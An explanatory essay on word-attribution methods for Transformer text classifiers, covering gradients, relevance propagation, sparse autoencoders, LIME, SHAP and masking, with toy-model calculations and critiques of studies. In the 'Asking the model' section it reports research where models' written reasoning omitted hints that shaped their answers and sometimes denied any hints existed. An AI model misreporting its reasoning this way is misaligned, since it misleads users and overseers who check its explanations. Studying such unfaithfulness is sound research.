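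One proof explains how so many attention patterns can work. A matched pair of brackets doesn't affect what comes next, so a model only needs the contributions of the two brackets to cancel out. Many attention patterns allow this, including one that gives every bracket the same weight. A second proof shows that two Transformers that behave differently can contain an identical weight matrix, so a person who inspects only that matrix can't tell which of the two models it came from.

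These results are evidence against what Wen and colleagues call myopic methods, which examine one head or matrix in isolation. They say the results do not contradict attempts to work out a particular model's whole mechanism. Bracket strings are also far simpler than reviews, although it is hard to see why a richer task would leave fewer solutions.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods avoid the problem of interpreting individual parts, because they calculate the effect of an input on the output through the entire network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give formulas for two common versions. Both compare the input x with a baseline b, an input meant to contain no information. The first multiplies the difference by the gradient of the output f:

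GAⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x)

The second, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

In a text classifier, j usually indexes the components of the tokens' input embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the results for its components. With integrated gradients, the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in output between the text and the baseline.

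The toy classifier, with its original weights of 1, 3 and 4, shows how the two versions differ. Suppose each word has a dial x that multiplies its weight a, where x is 1 when the word is fully present and 0 when it is absent. The gradient for a word is its attention weight times the difference between its value and the classifier's log odds, which are 0.75.

| Token | Gradient × input, all dials at 0 as baseline | Integrated gradients, "The" alone as baseline | Integrated gradients, all dials at 0.01 as baseline |
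|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.09 | 0 | −0.43 |
| dull | −1.03 | −2.22 | −4.75 |
| superb | +1.12 | +2.97 | +5.18 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the input. Deleting "superb" lowers the log odds by 2.25, twice its gradient, because attention shifts to the other words as "superb" is gradually removed.

The two columns for integrated gradients differ only in the baseline. When the baseline is "The" alone, the log odds start at 0 and the scores add up to 0.75. When the baseline turns all three dials down to 0.01, the attention weights don't change, so the log odds are 0.75 at both the baseline and the input, and the scores add up to 0. The individual scores would grow without limit if the dials were turned closer to 0. The signs are stable in this example, but the sizes depend on the baseline, which the user chooses before looking at the model.

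Gradients can also miss an influence. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* with the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is nearly flat when z is strongly negative. At z = −6 its gradient is only 0.0025, yet raising z to 2 increases the output from almost 0 to 2.13. Integrated gradients partly solve the problem because they include gradients from the steep part of the function. HETA adds second derivatives, which measure curvature, and the change in the output after masking each token.

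Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats integrated gradients and other methods by a wide margin on decoder models. One of their tests measured how much of the score falls on the sentence that contains the answer to a question. On a LLaMA model, HETA scored 5.10 and integrated gradients scored −0.28. These figures are hard to accept as they stand, because HETA's token scores are never negative and are normalised to a total of 1, so the measure as defined could not exceed 1. The researchers also used two language models to choose the words that count as correct, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

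*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) takes its baselines from real texts. For each token and layer, it subtracts the vector found in a text that the classifier confidently assigns to another class, multiplies the difference by the gradient and the average attention, and adds up the results over the layers. In one negative review, "It is very slow", the older method it builds on missed "slow", while Contrast-CAT ranked it first. Contrast-CAT also did best in the paper's deletion tests on BERT, but this result partly reflects its design, because the method runs a deletion test on its candidate explanations and keeps only those that do well.

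All of these methods need the model's parameters and software that can calculate derivatives. They take little compute and don't require anyone to interpret neurons. Xie and Al-Moubayed used 50 steps to approximate the integral, which a small classifier completes quickly.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions of the neurons in each layer should add up to the logit being explained. Each kind of layer has its own rule for passing relevance back. For example, a nonlinear function applied to one number at a time passes its relevance back unchanged.

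In the toy classifier, a rule that treats the attention weights as constants would return the attention-weighted values of 0, −0.75 and +1.50, which add up to 0.75 as required. The integrated gradients in the table above, 0, −2.22 and +2.97, also add up to 0.75. Checking that the total is preserved can therefore catch arithmetic errors, but it cannot show which way of dividing the total is right.

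Transformers were awkward for this method because its standard rules did not cover attention and layer normalisation, and early versions for Transformers left out the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for attention as well. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient form of it as

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

where z is the output, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ∇̃ is a gradient with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps. This means that it takes a single backward pass, like an ordinary gradient.

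The main work is writing the rules for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates much of this by applying the rules to the graph of operations that the software records during a prediction. Its subtitle calls the method "model-agnostic", meaning that it is not tied to one architecture, but it still needs access to every operation inside the model.

Relevance scores can differ from the effect of deleting a word, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where they do. Neither gradients nor relevance propagation is guaranteed to be faithful, so both have to pass the same planted-shortcut and word-deletion tests as LIME and Shapley values.

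### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network meant to separate features that share directions. It takes a vector from the model, expands it into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and reconstructs the original vector from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list corresponds to a single feature. They have applied the technique to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

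Training a sparse autoencoder requires the model's internal vectors for a lot of text, and someone then has to work out what thousands of features mean. Xie and Al-Moubayed note that people usually do this by reading the texts where a feature has its highest values, or by having a language model read them. This procedure failed for neuron 221, so a feature named this way needs checking on other kinds of text.

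Xie and Al-Moubayed tested a different use, scoring the features' importance for a sentiment decision. They took a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from those features. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, compared with 63% for a bag-of-words classifier. They scored each feature's contribution to the probe with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Then they altered the features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in its score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

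With a nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. Across 116 features, their correlation with the size of the effect was at most 0.28, and they had no reliable correlation with its direction. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to neutral sentences or deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features that an addition had changed, but only 0.52 for deletions.

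The low correlations are partly due to the study's design. The scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of a word, and the probe and GPT-2 could use different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because people want to know about the language model. The study covers only one layer of one small model, but it supports the warning in *Order in the Court* about relying on agreement between methods.

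### Circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers study circuits to learn how the parts of a network work together to produce an output. A common technique is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two similar texts, such as "not dull, superb" and "not superb, dull", copies one internal vector from the first run into the second, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, that vector carries information the label depends on. Testing every position, head and layer takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects from gradients, but it can miss nonlinear effects.

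Attribution graphs combine this approach with sparse features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used them to trace individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable substitute and graphed which features affected which others. When the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is direct evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

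This is a much richer explanation than a list of word scores, but it is hard to produce. The researchers needed full access to the model and a specially trained stand-in, and they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In a review classifier, much of what needs explaining could be how "not" acts on "dull", which happens largely through attention.

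### How hard is "hard to interpret"?

In 2026, someone who holds a Transformer's weights can compute a signed score for every word of a review in seconds and, with considerably more work, trace parts of the mechanism. The common description of Transformers as black boxes is therefore too strong when the weights are available. The obstacles above do not prove that a full explanation is impossible. Wen and colleagues rule out relying on single components, superposition has been established only in small networks, and Brunner and colleagues found that most tokens remain identifiable despite the mixing.

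Transformers are still difficult to interpret, and nobody can read one as they would a logistic regression. No current method turns the parameters of BERT-base into a complete and tested account of how it labels reviews, and the existing detailed accounts cover only selected behaviours. For someone with access to the weights, however, opacity alone is a weak reason to choose LIME or Shapley values over gradients, because both approaches produce word scores that need testing.

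## The case for testing the model from outside

The usual case for model-agnostic methods rests on more than opacity and has five premises:

1. The internals of a Transformer are hard to read.
2. Many questions about a classifier concern its behaviour, for instance whether the label would change without a certain word.
3. A user can answer such questions by changing the input and running the model again.
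4. The same procedure works for any architecture, so it allows comparisons between models.
5. It also works when the owner of a model offers only an interface for submitting texts and receiving outputs.

Therefore, a model-agnostic importance method is worth applying.

The argument for testing a model from outside depends little on how hard its internals are to read. Deleting an input word is an equally valid test of a logistic regression, although reading the weights makes it unnecessary. The argument's other premises matter more, and they need qualifying.

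### Changing the input

A moderator may want to know whether a classifier would still flag a message without one slang word. The moderator can test this directly by deleting the word and running the classifier again. The results for the toy classifier with its original weights are as follows.

| Text | Log odds | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.75 | 0.68 | positive |
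| Without "The" | 0.86 | 0.70 | positive |
| Without "dull" | 2.40 | 0.92 | positive |
| Without "superb" | −1.50 | 0.18 | negative |

These numbers are measurements of the model, not estimates. How much a user can learn from them depends on what the interface returns. A user who sees only labels would learn that "superb" matters but would miss the effect of "dull", even though removing "dull" raises the log odds by 1.65.

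An importance method condenses the effects of many possible removals into one score per word, and the effect of each removal depends on which other words remain. If "The" is already gone, removing "dull" raises the log odds by 2.14 instead of 1.65. A shortened text may also be unlike anything in the training data.

Some questions are about how words relate to each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a claim and its evidence both contain the name "Rodney". The match between the two mentions supports the verdict, but separate scores for the two tokens cannot show this.

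### Behaviour and mechanism

Removing a word can show that it affects the output, but not how. A logistic regression with a bias of 0.26 and weights of −0.11 for "The", −1.65 for "dull" and +2.25 for "superb" gives the same log odds as the toy classifier for all four texts in the table. But "The" counts against a positive label in the logistic regression, while in the toy classifier it has the value 0 and affects the output only by taking attention away from the other words.

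Removing two words at once distinguishes these models, because with only "superb" left, the toy classifier gives log odds of 3.00 and the regression gives 2.51. But further removal tests cannot identify the mechanism in general, because a lookup table that stored the toy classifier's log odds for every combination of the three words would give the same results as the classifier.

How much someone needs to know about the model depends on their goal. A user who wants to find out whether a director's name decides the label of a particular review only needs to know how the model behaves. A developer who wants to repair the model, or predict what it will do with unfamiliar texts, may need to know how it works internally.

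### Comparing different models

Sun notes that methods for highlighting important words usually work on a trained model, without modifying or retraining it. One can therefore delete the same words from the input of a logistic regression, a BERT classifier and a decoder, and compare the changes in log odds. The comparison should use whole words, because the models may split the same word into different tokens.

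With a classifier, the quantity to explain is clear. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a text generator has no such single quantity, because each token it outputs becomes an input for the next one. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black" in the prompt. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to an open model's answers to 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the tokens the model had generated got 29% of it and the question got 25%. This does not mean that the question mattered less to the answer as a whole.

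A chatbot that returns only a label fits the classifier pattern. If it writes reasoning first, the label depends partly on that reasoning. When removing a word from the review, the user then has to decide whether to keep the original reasoning or have the model generate new reasoning. The two tests can give different results.

### Systems behind an interface

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for models too complicated to understand and for models a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

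In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores. Race had an effect in this model after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

ProPublica studied the program from outside but did not change any inputs. A stand-in model fitted to existing cases can rely on a correlated feature instead of the one the program uses. Resubmitting one person's record with a single answer changed would isolate the effect of that answer. The case for external methods therefore depends on having an interface that accepts altered inputs, not just a record of past outputs.

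*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most high-performing language models are now available only through interfaces that hide their internals. Methods that need gradients can't be used on these models, and methods that need probabilities can't be used if the interface returns only text. Changing the input is still possible, but it takes a great deal of computation when the output is a long text. A review classifier needs only modest computation, since deleting each word of a 20-word text in turn takes only 20 extra runs.

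To avoid repeated queries for long outputs, Rezaee and colleagues train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses. The network learns which prompt sentences go with which response sentences, then scores the prompt sentences without querying the model again. They tested it on three language models that they treated as closed, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights are public. They describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling. The method therefore shares a weakness with ProPublica's analysis, because a prompt sentence can match a response sentence without having influenced it.

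### Available but unfaithful

Even when all five premises hold, they show only that someone can run a model-agnostic method, not that its scores are right. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. The classifier, a Transformer called BioLinkBERT, judged whether 200 medical studies used rigorous methods. GPT-4o, a general language model, then explained each prediction by repeatedly masking tokens, observing the classifier's output and scoring every token. This procedure would work with any text classifier.

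The researchers then measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the highest-scoring tokens. On this measure, SHAP reached 0.222 and GPT-4o only 0.025 to 0.029, depending on the instructions. SHAP picked out words relevant to a study's rigour, such as "randomized" and "blind". GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with SHAP's, although GPT-4o had examined more masked versions of the texts. Newer language models may do better, but they would need to be tested.

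The premises therefore support the weaker conclusion that a model-agnostic method is worth applying if someone also tests its scores on the same kind of model and text. Whether it is the best choice depends on the alternatives.

### Using an interpretable model instead

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building models that people can follow from the start instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that any stand-in used to explain a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If a stand-in agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell which explanations to trust. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

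This is a serious objection to additive surrogates such as LIME, but it does not apply to the result of a single removal, because the toy classifier's log odds do fall to −1.50 without "superb". Rudin suggests calling the output of many explanation methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would also describe importance scores fairly. She also mentions a neural network for x-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's health. She thinks an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed this, so she accepts that an imperfect explanation can be useful for finding such errors.

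Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables whose columns already mean something. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Individual words are weaker features because their meaning depends on context. On Xie and Al-Moubayed's film-review sentences, for example, the bag-of-words classifier did clearly worse than the linear probe on GPT-2's features.

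The gap may be smaller for other texts, such as spam with a few telltale words. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This is easy for text because a logistic regression trains quickly. If it performs as well as the Transformer, the organisation can use it instead and does not need LIME to explain it.

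### Training language models to be interpretable

Another option is to keep the large network but change how it learns. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, which can be topics, such as state elections, or matters of style, such as sarcasm. Between the Transformer and its output layer they placed a module that writes the final vector as a sum:

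h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the labelled concepts, u combines concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is a residual that the concepts do not capture. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of every output token is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to a logit. Steerling generates text, but Koh and colleagues introduced the same basic design for classifiers in 2020.

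To measure how much the module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using widely varying amounts of compute. They report that the module causes a small offset in how performance scales, and that this offset stays fixed as models grow. The evidence is still limited. The module made up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% of Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this handicapped the smallest models and probably makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

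Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Steerling scored 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with an average of 45.4 for five comparable models. The relative gap grew from about 11% to 26%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and had different training data, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

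The main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. The developers kept the uninterpreted residual because removing it reduced performance too much. By their own measure, the concepts account for 88% of the logits before instruction tuning and 89% after, but these figures include the unlabelled concepts.

Madsen and colleagues see a general flaw in explaining models after training. They cite a finding by Brunet and colleagues (2022) that two models with nearly the same accuracy can give opposite-sign scores to the same feature. This is a problem when the goal is to explain the task, but when the goal is to explain what one deployed model does, the different scores may be correct, since the two models may use the feature differently.

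Steerling still needs an attribution method to connect its outputs to input words. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token, which is a removal test, and they estimate this change with integrated gradients. Their model has an advantage in this test because masked tokens appeared throughout its training. But none of this helps someone who has to explain an existing BERT classifier and cannot retrain it.

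### Using the weights when they are open

White-box methods are a stronger alternative for existing classifiers. In the medical study by Zhou and colleagues, integrated gradients scored 0.225 on the removal test, almost the same as SHAP's 0.222, and took the least time. The two methods' token scores had a correlation of only 0.37, so their explanations differed even though they did about equally well on this test.

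This evidence gives little reason to prefer SHAP if the weights are available and only one model is of interest. A model-agnostic method is more useful for comparing an open classifier with a closed one. It is also useful for checking integrated gradients, which Zhou and colleagues evaluated by changing the input and watching the output.

### Asking the model

A language model can also explain its label in words, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the answer. This works through any interface, and anyone can read the explanation. Rezaee and colleagues consider this approach circular, because the explanation comes from the same process that the user wants to verify.

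Experiments support this concern. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that parts of a prompt can systematically influence a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Chen and colleagues later extended the result to models trained for reasoning. In some cases, the models wrote that the question contained no hints, although hints had demonstrably affected their answers.

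Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. An explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but the steps it describes may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, while *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues the opposite.

A researcher can only show that a hint influenced an answer by comparing the model's answers with and without it, which is itself a test from outside. Users can check a written explanation of a label in the same way. If "superb" is the stated reason, they can delete the word and see whether the label or its probability changes.

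## What it means to remove a word

A text classifier always needs some input, so removing a word means choosing another input to give it, even if that is only the text with the word deleted. Leave-one-out scores, LIME and Shapley values all depend on this choice. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that it is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values, and they ask researchers to report it with their scores.

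### A value for every subset

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how the method removes features, which output it examines, and how it condenses the results into scores. They formalise the removal step as a subset function. For a text x and a set S of positions to keep, a subset function F gives one output, and it must meet the following condition:

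F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x and x′ have the same words at the positions in S

The words removed from the input, those at positions outside S, cannot influence the result of a subset function. A subset function extends a particular model if it also gives that model's ordinary output when S contains every position. This definition doesn't fix the values for smaller subsets, so the same model has many possible extensions.

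Under deletion, the toy classifier's subset function gives "The", "dull" and "superb" their original weights of 1, 3 and 4 and values of 0, −2 and +3.

| Words kept | Calculation | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0/0 | 0 (by convention) |
| The | 0/1 | 0 |
| dull | −6/3 | −2 |
| superb | 12/4 | 3 |
| The, dull | −6/4 | −1.5 |
| The, superb | 12/5 | 2.4 |
| dull, superb | 6/7 | 0.857 |
| The, dull, superb | 6/8 | 0.75 |

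The formula gives no value for an empty text, so the table uses log odds of 0, which make the two classes equally likely. BERT does produce a prediction for an empty text, since it still receives the classification token, but this prediction has no particular meaning because BERT was trained on complete reviews.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so the toy example has 8 and a 20-word review has more than a million. The simplest summary is the leave-one-out score, which is the output for the full text minus the output without one word. The toy classifier's scores are −0.11 for "The", −1.65 for "dull" and +2.25 for "superb". They add up to 0.49, but the log odds of the full text and the empty text differ by 0.75. In a logistic regression on word counts, the two numbers would be equal, because a word contributes the same amount whatever else is in the text. In the toy classifier, a word's effect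 depends on which other words remain. Leave-one-out measures that effect only with all the others present, whereas Shapley values average it over every subset of the others.

### Deleting, masking and rewriting

Deletion works through any interface that accepts text. It often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The film is but the cast is superb", and it moves every later word to a new position. Replacing the word with a mask token, the symbol that BERT's pre-training used for hidden words, keeps the length and the positions. Two other options, replacing the token's vector with zeros and setting the attention to that token to zero, require more control over the model than a text interface normally offers. In the toy, which has no positions, setting the attention to zero is the same as deletion.

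A mask token also has an effect of its own. Suppose the toy classifier has one with weight 2. The leave-one-out scores then depend on the mask token's value:

| Word | Deletion | Mask with value 0 | Mask with value +1 | Mask with value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.11 | +0.08 | −0.14 | +0.31 |
| dull | −1.65 | −0.96 | −1.25 | −0.68 |
| superb | +2.25 | +1.75 | +1.42 | +2.08 |

The classifiers in all four columns give identical outputs for every text without a mask token, but the score for "The" changes sign between columns, and the size of the score for "dull" varies by a factor of more than two. LIME's precision in tests with a planted shortcut also changed with the replacement token.

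A third approach fills the gap with ordinary words. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a token's score comes from averaging the prediction over possible replacements instead of inserting a fixed value such as zero. If a language model chooses the replacements to suit the remaining words, this approximates the average output over all texts that contain those words:

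F(x, S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Unlike deletion, it measures what a word adds to what its context already suggests. In "The film is dull but the cast is superb", "but" makes praise likely, so most replacements for "superb" would be positive and the average output might hardly change. "Superb" would then get a low score even if the classifier had relied on it heavily.

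Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use a modern language model to write the replacements. Like LIME, their method fits an additive surrogate to the classifier's outputs for many altered versions of one text. It works as follows:

1. The program chooses 20 different sets of words to mask, with a preference for words that already seem important.
2. For each set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes exactly one new text. It must keep the unmasked words verbatim and fill the gaps fluently.
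3. For half of the texts, the instructions ask for replacements that preserve the predicted label. For the other half, they ask for replacements that push the classifier towards another label, and they forbid synonyms of important masked words.
4. The classifier labels the 20 texts, and the program fits one weight per original word. Texts closer to the original in wording and meaning count for more.

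The method was tested on BERT-base classifiers with 150 correctly classified texts: 50 from SST-2 (the two-class version of the film-review set), 50 from HateXplain (a collection of toxic posts), and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. The table shows how well each method ranked the words that human annotators had marked. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
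|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken sentences, but broken sentences should push a ranking towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing LIME's scores would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both. This could happen if the researchers calculated LIME's scores for one fixed class in every text. That would reverse the ranking on CoLA, where every test sentence is unacceptable, and give chance-level results overall on SST-2, where half the reviews are positive. The comparison with LIME is therefore doubtful, although LIME-LLM also beat the other methods.

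The test compares scores with human annotations, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. LIME-LLM also doesn't fit the definition of a subset function, because its new text depends on the masked words, whose synonyms are banned, and on the target label, which the instructions use. Its scores may partly reflect which words Claude treats as decisive for a label.

### Inputs the model has never seen

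The main argument for fluent replacements is that masked and shortened texts are out of distribution, and models can respond to them strangely. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this by repeatedly removing the least important word as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Its text models were recurrent networks, not Transformers.

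The model for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, gave the same answers after the questions were cut to an average of 2.3 words. For example, when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the shortened questions.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training does not reward a model for low confidence on a fragment, so high confidence after a removal is not good evidence that the remaining words justify the answer. In one example, the question was where the Broncos practised, and the passage also described where the Panthers did. Removing "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the prediction didn't change. The low score for "Broncos" was accurate because the model did not need the word to make its prediction. Feng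 and colleagues treat this as a fault in the model, not in leave-one-out.

Models' predictions on fragments are partly systematic. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened inputs from SNLI, the Stanford natural language inference dataset, to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original model 81% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Both models had probably learned from the data to associate the same words with particular labels. SNLI was already known to contain patterns that let a model predict labels from the second sentence alone.

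The usual concern about unfamiliar inputs, from Hooker and colleagues (2019), is that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, since replacing the words caused the drop, and that a model trained with masked texts would be a different model.

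Hase and colleagues' own objection is about how people interpret the scores. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The output for that token depends largely on the pre-trained model, the random seed and the training settings, yet it is used to compute every score. The equivalent in the toy classifier is a mask value that could just as well have been +1 as −1.

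This argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned, but less so for a moderator who wants to know whether deleting a slang word would get a message past the filter. People do send odd and incomplete messages, and the classifier's response to them is part of how the deployed system behaves.

To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a model of the same design with more pre-training, on SNLI and SST-2. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens for each method, so they attributed differences in accuracy to the replacement. Mask tokens and zero attention did best. On SST-2, replacing vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than zero attention for RoBERTa.

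Averaging over fluent replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising if fluent text is supposed to solve the problem. But accuracy is a poor measure of that approach. If a language model fills "the cast is …" with "awful", the result is a normal sentence with a different meaning, so a change in the classifier's label is not an error.

### Training with masked texts

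Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts as well. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the replacements they tested, none of which were fluent.

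Training on shortened texts also changed the results of removal tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. The average drop was 56 percentage points for ordinary models and 32 for those trained on shortened texts. Much of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary models therefore seems to have come from the models' erratic response to texts with missing words, although the retrained models may also use different words.

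In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of the texts in each batch intact. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens. BERT-style pre-training masks only about 15% of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning may erase what a model learned about the mask token.

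Training RoBERTa with masking caused no loss of accuracy on complete texts in tests on 16 datasets, although it took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a model should do at least as well on it as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than this baseline, while models trained with masking reached it. A statistical test comparing the models' internal vectors also found that only masked training kept masked texts consistently in-distribution. Passing this test does not prove that masked texts are in-distribution, because the test may have missed a difference.

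Such training should produce sensible outputs because the usual loss function is minimized when the model gives a masked text the probability of each label among training texts that share the remaining words. If 60% of reviews are positive, a fully masked review should receive log odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The meaning of the empty text then comes from the data, so it no longer has to be set by convention.

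Madsen and colleagues found that scores based on masking were the most faithful in these models. They masked the highest-scoring words step by step and measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On SST-2, leave-one-out reached 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8, but on one reasoning task both reached about 40. Because the measure also relies on masking words, scores calculated by masking have an advantage. The researchers did not compare these results with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the measure invalid there.

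Masked training suits a developer who can plan for explanations before deployment, but a user who retrained an existing classifier would be explaining a different model. Decoder models usually have no mask token, so Madsen and colleagues suggest telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that a marker stands for redacted text. This would work through an interface, but they did not test how well.

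Steerling-8B's training included texts masked at rates between 0 and 1 from the start. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, write that this teaches the model to represent the absence of information at a position.

### When evidence is redundant

Making the inputs familiar does not solve another problem, which arises when several words support the same label. Add the word "brilliant" to the toy classifier's vocabulary, with the same weight and value as "superb", and delete words from "The dull superb brilliant":

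| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.50 |
| Without "superb" | 0.75 |
| Without "brilliant" | 0.75 |
| Without both | −1.50 |
| Without "dull" | 2.67 |

Each praising word has a leave-one-out score of 0.75, but removing both lowers the log odds by 3.00 and changes the label. "Dull" has a score of −1.17, so it would come first in a list sorted by absolute value, even though the classifier labels the review positive. If the text were only "superb brilliant", both words would score 0, because the log odds would stay at 3 after removing either one.

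Using probabilities instead of log odds makes the problem of redundancy worse. In a logistic regression with no bias and two words of weight 4, removing one word lowers the log odds from 8 to 4 but the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982, so each word's probability-based score is less than 0.02. Feng and colleagues define leave-one-out in terms of probability, and such scores can be small simply because the model is very confident.

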